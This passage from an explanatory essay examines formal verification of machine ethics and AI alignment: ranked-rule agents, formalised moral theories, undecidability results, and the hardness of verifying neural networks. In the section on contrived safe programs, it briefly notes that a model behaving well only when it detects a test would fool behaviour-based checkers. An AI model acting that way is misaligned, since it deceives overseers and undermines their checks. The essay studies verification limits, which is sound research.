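| Turn right | Damaging itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The program compares the worst risk of each plan first, so it turns left. If two plans tie on their worst risk, it compares their lesser risks. In another example, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Both landings risk damaging critical infrastructure, but landing in the field also risks hitting objects on the ground, so the program chooses the road.

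To verify the program, Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every course a program could take. They chose a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head on and may appear or disappear at any moment. The checker confirmed several statements of this form:

always (if the agent believes its plan risks hitting something on the ground, it believes that every untried plan risks that or hitting an aircraft)

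Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the tool checks the code the agent will run. This avoids the errors that arise when a proof about software relies on a description that differs from the program.

The proof also relies on a separate planner, which proposes the plans and labels each with the rules it might break. In these experiments the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, add that the system treats its behaviour in normal circumstances as ethical by default. The 2016 proof therefore shows only that the agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner fails to notice a person to the left of the runway, the aircraft will turn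 left and the proof will still hold. The ranking of plans also ignores probability, so a tiny risk of hitting a person counts as worse than the certain destruction of every runway light.

The designers supply the ranking, and they can easily get it wrong. For example, the code printed in the earlier paper lists the ranks for the brake-failure example in reverse, probably by mistake. A program that applied the paper's definition to those ranks would head straight for the manned aircraft, and it would still pass a check that it follows its ranking.

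### The house that would not evacuate

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish checking whether a system implements its ethical rules correctly from checking whether they are the right rules. They ran into the difference while programming a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine, from Catholic theology, sets conditions for acts with both good and bad effects. One condition is that a bad effect must not be the means to a good one.

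They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They then simulated a fire at night, when people could see to leave only if the lights were on. Having the lights on was therefore a bad effect that served as the means to a good one, which the doctrine forbids, so the house did not evacuate people. The program had applied the doctrine correctly, and each number looks reasonable on its own.

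Dennis and Fisher say that many people would have approved these values without noticing the problem. They are replying to some researchers who argue that a system's values need no further verification if the people affected approve them. The team could not at first agree on a solution. They now lean towards keeping the moral theory and changing the description of the situation, so that electricity use is a separate consequence of having the lights on rather than a means to the evacuation.

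They also recommend checking particular scenarios, for example that the house is always evacuated in a fire, by day or night. This can expose a bad rule, but only in scenarios where somebody already knows the right answer.

### Ranked values in Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump want developers to use ranked rules throughout the training of an AI system, not just to filter its actions afterwards, an approach they call Formal Raising. So far they have published a small program that compares actions and a plan for using its verdicts in training. Their example ranking gives protection of life a priority of 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying violates only truthfulness, so the program prefers the lie without needing a separate exception for lies that save lives.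 If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that its rules don't settle the choice, and a person can step in.

Writing rules out makes it easy to look for their unwelcome consequences. The example ranking treats non-discrimination as a strict rule that overrides all the priorities, including protection of life. The program would therefore choose to endanger somebody's life rather than use a discriminatory criterion to save it. It also records only whether an action endangers life, so it cannot distinguish a danger to one person from a danger to a thousand.

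Drechsler and Plump accept that someone, or some other software, has to decide whether a conversation counts as manipulation before the program can give a verdict on it. They think verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques, and suggest verifying narrower parts, such as a model's use of tools.

### Kant's test in a proof assistant

The programs above apply rules that somebody has already chosen. A moral theory is supposed to explain why those rules are right, and researchers have formalised some theories too. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for doing this. It has three layers: a deontic logic, a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and particular cases. The user can change any layer and see what follows.

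LogiKEy translates statements about obligation into statements about possible worlds, in a general language that existing software can process. For example, O(p and q) becomes "for all worlds w and v, if v is ideal from the standpoint of w, then p and q are both true in v". The proof assistant Isabelle can then check arguments step by step. A companion program, Nitpick, searches for small imaginary situations in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If it finds a situation in which all the axioms of a theory are true, the theory is consistent.

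*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) used this approach to formalise Immanuel Kant's universal law test. The test applies to maxims, which are principles of the form "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Singh treats a maxim as forbidden if everybody adopting it would defeat its goal.

The proof that lying is wrong defines a liar as someone who knowingly says something false and needs someone to believe it. It also assumes that if everybody lied about a particular matter, nobody would believe what they said about it. If everybody adopted the liar's maxim, the liar's goal would fail, so the test forbids lying. Jokes pass because they can amuse people who do not believe them.

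Through the formalisation, Singh found that the test produces contradictions if it applies to circular maxims, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore required that the circumstances not already contain the act or the goal, a condition philosophers had not discussed.

Other results are weaker than they look. Singh proves that it is permissible to lie to a murderer about where their victim is hiding, and presents this as a formal version of Korsgaard's argument. But the proof omits the assumptions about belief that Korsgaard's argument depends on. Singh also devised eight tests of faithfulness to Kantian philosophy. An earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two and the new one passes all eight, which is unsurprising because Singh used the tests while developing it.

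A cleverly chosen maxim can also defeat the test. For example, "lie for easy money only if your name is John Doe" passes, because even if everyone adopted it, too few people would lie to destroy trust. The proof assistant cannot decide which circumstances are morally relevant, and Singh accepts that somebody must do so first.

### Hume's gap and Gewirth's reply

In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that writers on morality pass from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Many philosophers conclude that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. There are trivial exceptions, since "the ward is full" implies "the ward is full or everyone ought to wear a hat", but no one can learn what to do from such an inference.

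The "ought" in a computer-checked proof comes from starting assumptions that are easy to identify. Singh added Kant's test as an axiom after Nitpick showed that it does not follow from the deontic logic alone. For Dennis and colleagues' aircraft, the "ought" comes from the ranking, and for the hospital robots, it comes from their codes. If someone rejects these assumptions, the proofs provide no reason to accept them.

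The philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed that one moral principle needs no moral premise, because anyone who acts for a purpose must accept it or contradict themselves. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, checked the argument in Isabelle. It runs from an agent's own point of view:

1. I act for some purpose.
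2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me.
5. So I have a right to them, meaning that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Isabelle can verify the whole proof in under a second, but only because the researchers added premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something is possible and an agent must regard it as good, it ought to be the case. Another is that if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. A third is that someone interferes with a thing exactly when it is no longer possible. With these premises, step 4 implies that I ought to have freedom and well-being. It follows that it ought to be possible for me to have them, and therefore that nobody ought to interfere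 with them.

The first added premise takes the argument from "good" to "ought". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this "ought" as instrumental, meaning that it concerns what an agent should do to achieve its purposes. A critic can object that such an "ought" places no duty on anyone else. A chess player who wants to win ought to protect their queen, but their opponent has no duty to leave it alone. The formula does not specify whose purposes the obligation serves, so the proof can turn it into an obligation on everyone.

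Gewirth's defenders can answer that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. Nobody can pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so an agent cannot treat losing them as acceptable. The critic can accept this and still deny that other people have a duty. I may be bound to resist anyone who threatens my freedom even if I don't believe they are doing wrong. Isabelle cannot resolve this dispute, but the formal proof shows which premise the two sides disagree about.

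Like a coherent utility function, a consistent moral theory can still be bad. Nitpick found a situation with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the axioms of Gewirth's theory are true, so the axioms are consistent. It also found the Kantian theory consistent. But an egoist could write consistent axioms too, by requiring all agents to pursue their own purposes and giving them no duties to others.

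Fuenmayor and Benzmüller discuss András Kornai's proposal to make advanced AI safe by designing it to follow Gewirth's principle, so that it would always respect human rights. The proposal assumes that a system can recognise both itself and humans as agents. But even if Gewirth is right, a system that violated the principle would only be contradicting itself, and that would not stop it from acting. Designers would have to make it obey the principle, and they could make it obey a worse one in the same way.

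### How hard moral theories are to compute

Even if everyone agreed on a moral theory, a machine might be unable to work out what that theory requires. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines this problem for the main kinds of moral theory.

Consequentialist theories judge acts by their outcomes. Stenseke starts with an agent that can instantly learn the value of any outcome. Finding the best single action out of 1,000 takes 1,000 checks. But actions can combine in unexpected ways, as two drugs can each be helpful alone and harmful together, so the agent may have to evaluate every combination. With n possible actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four actions and more than a billion for thirty. If the order also matters, four actions give 64 possible plans and thirty give about 7 × 10³². When a plan's value can be anything, the agent must check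 every plan, because any unchecked one might be the best.

Real problems usually have more structure, which can make them easier. For many of these problems, the claim that no efficient method exists depends on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP. Real problems are harder in other ways, because agents must predict outcomes from incomplete information while the world changes. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) also study the complexity of judging whole plans, which most ethical principles for machines do not cover because they were written for single actions.

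Rule-based theories can also be hard to apply. Checking one act against one rule can take a single step, but a rule such as "do not cause harm" requires predicting what the act will cause. Applying general rules also takes logical reasoning, and if the rules use words like "every" and "some" freely, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from them. Stenseke finds such difficulties in most of the problems these theories pose, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

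That conclusion applies to machines that must always find the best answer, and people do not meet that standard either. Dennis and colleagues' aircraft avoids the problem by ranking only the few plans that its planner offers. The proof therefore covers only the choice among those plans, and there may be a much better one that the planner did not generate. A designer could also accept approximate answers, but would then have to decide how far from the best they may be. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation only 50. Whether 50 is good enough is another moral question, which the designer must answer before anyone can write the specification.

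## Has it been proved that alignment cannot be verified?

Several papers argue that even if a designer had settled such moral questions and written a precise specification, nobody could verify that an advanced AI system meets it. Mathematicians have proved that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. This does not imply that nobody can verify a particular system, but some of the papers wrongly infer that it does.

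### From the halting problem to a safety checker

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm, D, existed, someone could write a program G that reads the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. G then runs for ever if D's output is "it stops", and stops if D's output is "it runs for ever". When G is given its own code, D's output is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

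Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to harmful behaviour. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any program M, and write a new program that runs M in isolation and then opens a safe it is forbidden to open.
2. The new program reaches the forbidden act only if M stops. It is therefore unsafe if M stops and safe if M runs for ever.
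3. A checker that judged every program correctly would reveal whether M stops, whatever M is. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the whole construction in three lines of code. It would work for any forbidden act that a program can either perform or avoid, such as opening a safe.

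The difficulty lies in confirming that a program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that a checker can eventually catch every unsafe program of this kind by running it until the safe opens. But a thousand uneventful steps do not show that the next one will be uneventful, and no system of checkable certificates covers every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones. For a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", both compliance and violation are hard to confirm. Answering today's customers does not show that the program will answer tomorrow's, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

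### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises Turing's result to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. One example is the property of never recommending a lethal dose. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

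Rice's theorem is about all programs, including ones that nobody would write, so it does not rule out proofs about a particular program. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Rice's theorem also applies to whether a program ever prints the letter X, or whether it sorts lists correctly. It therefore gives no reason to think that alignment is harder to verify than the ordinary properties that engineers already prove about programs.

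Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argued that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so a guarantee about the system would require a guarantee about every program. CSER answers that engineers could design the system not to run arbitrary programs. Current AI agents do write and run their own code, so this restriction would make them much less useful. But engineers can also limit what the code can affect. If the computer that runs it has no connection to the safe, no program can open the safe, so nobody needs to know which programs stop.

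Whether Rice's theorem covers language models depends on how they are described. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that an idealised transformer that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can carry out any computation that a computer can, and Rice's theorem applies to such systems. A real model has limited text length and stores its numbers with fixed precision, so it is a finite machine, and a checker could in principle examine every case.

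### Safe programs that a checker must miss

Some individual programs are also hard to verify. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof, so nobody can certify that this short, legible program will never open the safe.

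For any sound checker, one can also write a safe program that it will never certify. The program searches for a certificate from that checker that the program itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker certified the program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the checker would not be sound. A sound checker therefore never certifies it, the search never ends, and the safe stays shut. Such a program is only slightly longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers, adding fewer than 950 characters to the checker's own code each time.

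These programs are contrived, and ordinary ones are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running the longest programs for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but 128 steps were enough to catch every unsafe program, whatever its length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from programs written to defeat the checker, not from typical ones.

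That is only mildly reassuring about AI, because training does not pick programs at random. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test would fool a checker that relies on observing its behavior, even if the model contains no copy of the checker's code. The theorems do not establish how likely training is to produce such a model.

### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose that developers start with components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction, so developers don't need an algorithm that can judge every other system.

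Their main requirement is that the system always stops. A single pass through a neural network meets it, because the network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If the input has L bits, a checker could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs.

An easier method is to filter the outputs. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has written a judge function, which takes an input and an output and classifies the output as acceptable or unacceptable. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge accepts. One can then prove in a few lines that every reply passes the judge, without knowing anything about the network. But the proof is useful only to the extent that the judge is correct. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main difficulty in practice, and for human values this is the same problem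 as writing the specification.

The filter also judges one output at a time, but an agent runs a language model in a loop. A judge that sees each prescription separately might approve two drugs that are dangerous together. The loop might also never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, so that a judge could assess the complete run.

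The proposal to make alignment decidable by guaranteeing that a system stops works only if the system's inputs are limited too. For any program M, consider a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and opens the safe if M has stopped by then. This second program always finishes, but it keeps the safe shut for every n only if M never stops. No algorithm can decide that for every M, so none can judge all programs of this form. A transformer encoder, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers, also always finishes, but *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that for a broad class of these encoders no algorithm can decide whether there is an input, of any length, that makes the encoder answer "yes". Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable, and for many encoders so does storing numbers with a fixed number of digits. Real systems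 have both limits, so the proposal works once a designer states them.

### Guarantees for every finite configuration

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines does not remove the difficulty, using a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects and the relations between them, such as a group of computers and a list of which ones are connected. Anyone can check whether a statement is true of one such structure by going through its objects. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it is true of all finite structures.

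The proof uses the halting problem again. For any program M, we can write a statement describing a table that records a complete run of M. Each row is a moment and each column is a memory cell. The first row contains the starting data, each later row follows from the one before by M's instructions, and in the last row M has stopped. A finite table fits this description exactly when M stops, so the statement "no such table exists" is true of all finite structures exactly when M never stops.

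Gumbau Mezquita concludes that one can decide whether a system is safe on any single hardware configuration, but not whether it is safe on all possible ones. Hardly anybody needs the second guarantee. A hospital that runs a model on 8 servers and might expand to 100 needs a guarantee for at most 100 servers. If the size of each server is also limited, the number of configurations is finite, so the question is decidable. If a developer wants a guarantee for every size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out a proof for that developer's own design. Dafny, for example, proved insertion sort correct for lists of every length.

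Gumbau Mezquita argues that advanced AI needs the wider guarantee because it may rewrite itself into any configuration. But if a system runs on a computer with fixed memory, its code is stored in that memory, and rewriting the code moves the computer from one of its possible states to another. Checking that one finite machine therefore covers every version of the system. The argument applies only to a system that can acquire more hardware without limit, and a specification could forbid that.

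### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also has a separate theorem about self-modification, treated as a rule that turns each program into a successor. According to the theorem, for certain rules no algorithm can decide for every program whether the successor has the same status as the original, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never answers anything must stay unsafe. Some programs then keep their status while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies to the property of keeping it.

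The theorem does not imply the stronger conclusion that Gumbau Mezquita then draws, that even if we know the present program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. That conclusion would mean that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes could have a lasting certificate. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that answers no input except possibly 0. If we know the present program is safe, we therefore know that its successor is unsafe. No algorithm can decide, in this example, whether the present program is safe.

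Other rules do cause the problem that Gumbau Mezquita has in mind. Suppose each program writes the code of its successor. A harmless program could write "run M, then open the safe", and no algorithm can determine, for every M, whether that successor will open the safe. A developer can avoid this by having the system adopt a successor only if it comes with a proof that it meets the original specification and leaves the proof checker unchanged. Such a system could still change indefinitely. For example, a program that answers every question with "1" could be followed by one that answers "2", then "3" and so on. Each version computes something different, but it is easy to prove that they all answer every question.

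An AI system that accepts only successors with a proof of safety must turn down some good ones. Gumbau Mezquita cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Some safe successors will therefore have no proof of safety in the chosen formal system. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that appointing a second AI as supervisor only raises the same problem for the supervisor.

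### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no verifier of AI systems can have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

Generality therefore includes completeness. According to Agarwal, a verifier can have any two of soundness, generality and speed. An exhaustive search can be sound and general but slow. A check over a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast. A learned score, like the ones developers use in training, is fast and applies to every system, but a misaligned system sometimes passes.

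Agarwal offers three arguments, based on computing time, internal structure and finite evidence. The first is that a sound and general verifier would have to solve problems that are NP-hard for simple neural networks and undecidable for idealised transformers, so it could not be fast. For the simple networks, this assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. If the argument is right, it establishes the trilemma by itself. The other two are meant to show additional barriers, but both have gaps.

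The argument from internal structure begins with the fact that one can swap two neurons in a network without changing any output. Suppose a network computes

3 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

with one neuron for each term. Swapping the neurons, along with the weights 3 and 5, only changes the order of the sum. Agarwal says that a sound verifier must give both versions the same verdict, because they compute the same thing. But Agarwal also says that one version may be aligned and the other misaligned, in which case the verifier is wrong about one of them.

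The evidence for that last claim concerns a different situation. Agarwal cites the CoinRun experiment, where an agent that runs to the right and one that seeks the coin behave alike only on the training levels. Moving the coin tells those agents apart, but it would not tell apart two networks that differ only by a swap, because they behave alike on every possible level. The other studies Agarwal cites do not supply the missing case either. Some concern models that match only on training or test data. One shows that networks with the same outputs can work differently inside, but that difference does not make one of them misaligned.

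The claim also conflicts with the argument from computing time, which assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes, so that the two versions are equally aligned. Swapping two neurons only changes the order in which the computer stores them, and it is hard to see how that could change a goal. The versions therefore seem equally aligned even if alignment is defined by a system's internal goals, as one might define it because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite goals can produce identical behaviour.

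The argument from finite evidence is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it hasn't examined. Like Arvan's argument, this applies to tests but not to proofs. A verifier that reads the parameters can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, if the last step of a network is max(0, x), we know without testing any inputs that its output is never negative.

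### How hard finite networks are to check

Only the trilemma's claim about computing time remains, and computing time is a serious obstacle even for finite systems. The simplest method, trying every input, is impossible in practice for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

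A verifier can do better by using the network's structure. In a ReLU network, one of the simplest kinds, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Each neuron is therefore either "off" and outputs 0, or "on" and outputs z. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly check the inputs that produce that pattern. But n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

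Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that violates a simple property of such a network is NP-complete. One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. In the problem called 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "a is true or b is true or c is false", and must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause, the network computes

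1 − max(0, c − a − b)

which is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for every other combination of true and false. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes a penalty for each input x:

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties. With 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always determine whether the output stays below 50 could solve any such puzzle with 50 clauses, and the same construction works for any number of clauses.

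All the inputs here lie between 0 and 1, so limiting the range of inputs does not make the problem easy. Agarwal's example, a verifier that is sound and fast over a limited range, therefore works for networks of any size only if it may fail to certify some networks that are safe within that range.

The result describes the worst case. As Großmann notes, it does not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. Few networks have a difficult logic puzzle built into them, and existing tools verify many networks of moderate size.

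Transformers can be much harder to verify in the worst case. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each attention step, the operation that brings in information from elsewhere in the text, picks out a single position. It considers the problem of deciding whether any text makes the transformer answer "yes", which we can think of as giving a forbidden output. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP.

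A small transformer can recognise a very long count. To check that a text runs through 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, it only has to compare each number with the one before. With n digits, the shortest text that passes contains 2^n numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such texts in rows and have the transformer compare each entry with the one above it, so it can check a count up to 2^(2^n). For n = 10, this is about 10^308. A transformer of modest size might therefore have a forbidden output that only a text of more than 10^308 symbols would trigger.

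A model that accepts at most a million tokens will never receive such a text, so the result matters less in practice than it may seem to. When length is limited, finding a bad input is a problem in NP, because one can check any suggested input by running the model on it. The result also applies to transformers with simplified attention, while real ones blend information from many positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends this simplification on the grounds that attention in real transformers often concentrates on very few positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such long counts and would be easier to verify. They have already found restrictions on attention that make the problem somewhat easier.

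If there is a deadline of T steps, a checker can find out whether a program will open the safe in that time by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program has time to do this unless the checker takes nearly all T steps. In a simulation with eight deadlines, a checker that ran programs for half the allowed time was wrong every time about the program written against it. The same argument shows that an always-correct checker needs about 2^m steps for some programs on a machine with m bits of memory.

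### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not establish how long the hardest cases take, so computer scientists have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated. It states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above 0. The known algorithms are consistent with this. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists one that takes about 1.308^n steps.

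In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), its algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly

exp(n / √log n)

steps. The square root grows without limit, though very slowly, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for every fixed δ.

Any lower bound that assumed the hypothesis is now unsupported. In the construction above, a puzzle with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with n + m neurons. If the hypothesis had been true, checking such networks would take exponential time in the number of neurons. It may still take that long, but the argument for this no longer works.

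The other results in this area still hold. 3-SAT and the verification of ReLU networks are still NP-complete, and whether P equals NP is still unknown. Turing's, Rice's and Trakhtenbrot's theorems do not depend on the hypothesis, and neither does the proof that the transformer problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

The new algorithm does not make verification fast either. Taken literally, its formula gives fewer steps than 1.308^n only when n, the number of variables, is more than about a million, and at that size both step counts have over 100,000 digits. A verifier would also first have to translate the network into a 3-SAT puzzle. If a network with N neurons needed a puzzle with N² variables, solving the puzzle would take far longer than trying all 2^N patterns of neurons.

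### Guarantees that remain possible

The theorems concern checkers that must be right about every program, so a developer can avoid them by restricting the program's design, as Melo and colleagues propose, or by choosing requirements that a program can visibly meet. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a requirement on a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour can show that the program has met it. "Publishes a signed record before acting" can be confirmed this way, because nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never leaks a secret" can't be, so a developer who needs it has to limit the program or block leaks while it runs.

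A checker can also answer "unknown". It then has to approve every program it is obliged to approve and no dangerous ones, but it may reject or leave undecided any other safe program. Pérez-Acle measured how often such checkers succeed in small cases. Sound methods determined whether a program was safe for 98.2 per cent of the 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and they made no errors. A cruder rule, which approved only systems that contained no forbidden operation anywhere, accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. The theorems imply that a sound checker will miss some safe programs, but not how many. It could miss nearly all safe large language models, and we can only find out by trying to verify such models.

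The remaining option is to accept a small probability of failure. Adding randomness to the checker is not enough, because Pérez-Acle shows that a randomised checker that was right at least two thirds of the time on every program could be turned into an ordinary algorithm that was always right, which Turing's theorem rules out. None of the theorems rules out a statistical guarantee about one system, like the one for the sorting program, but such a guarantee requires far more trials when failures must be very rare. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion with the same 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need about 3 billion successful trials in a row instead of 3,000.

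## What can be proved about AI systems in practice?

In the worst case, checking a neural network is NP-complete, but tools can still prove facts about many particular networks. A very small one is enough to show how. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

where ReLU(z) is max(0, z). Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so the output is simply the distance between the inputs, which is never more than 1.

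### Bounds on a network's output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network one step at a time. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each difference lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLU step, each term lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This calculation proves that the output is at most 2 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

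The method is sound because the true output always lies inside the calculated range, but it is incomplete. The network meets a specification that requires its output to stay below 1.5, yet the method cannot certify this. The calculated upper bound is too high because the method treats the two terms as independent, although they can never both be 1.

One remedy is to split each input's range in half, which gives four cases for two inputs. When both inputs fall in the same half, they differ by at most 0.5, so each term is at most 0.5 and the sum is at most 1. When they fall in different halves, one difference is never positive, so one term is 0 and the other is at most 1. The sum is therefore at most 1 in every case, and the bound is exact. However, a small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of each would give about 10^236 cases.

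Another remedy is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the output is at most

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and one pass gives the exact answer. In larger networks, the lines usually give somewhat loose bounds. Modern tools then split the problem by whether a particular neuron is on or off and calculate new bounds for each case. A tool that keeps splitting until it has fixed every neuron as on or off is complete, but it may take exponential time.

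Katz and colleagues, who proved the NP-completeness result in 2017, also verified experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. For most of the networks, they proved that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the output is never that the way is clear. Researchers have since tried verification tools on much larger networks. By 2022, an annual competition for these tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the problems for that classifier allowed only a single pixel to change.

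Most properties of this kind concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Others are limits on a controller's output. Neither kind comes close to describing a system's goals. For example, a medical model can be robust and still recommend the same harmful drug to every similar patient. Proofs are also harder for the largest language models, which are more than a thousand times the size of that image classifier and use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

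Even for controllers, a direct proof may be impossible to find. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann doubts that anyone can find a closed-form proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. The plan relies instead on certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The programme grew out of "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. This approach combines a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof or, where certainty is impossible, an upper limit on the probability of harm.

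Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a drug pump. In the world model, the drug level in the patient's blood changes by one step each minute, rising with probability 1/3 and falling with probability 2/3. Level 10 is dangerous, and the treatment ends if the level reaches 0. The specification requires that a patient who starts at level 2 has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching level 10.

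The designer could offer this function as a certificate:

V(level) = 2^(level − 10)

V doubles when the level rises and halves when it falls, so its expected value a minute later is

1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V

V therefore never increases on average. It is also never negative, and it equals 1 at the dangerous level. If the chance of reaching that level were higher than V's starting value, V would have to increase on average. The chance is therefore at most that starting value, 2^(−8), or about 0.4 per cent, so the controller passes. The exact chance is 0.29 per cent.

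Finding such a function can take a long search, but checking this one takes a line of algebra. For complicated systems, Ammann suggests training a neural network to act as the certificate. The AI that searches for the certificate need not be trustworthy, because the checker will reject an invalid one.

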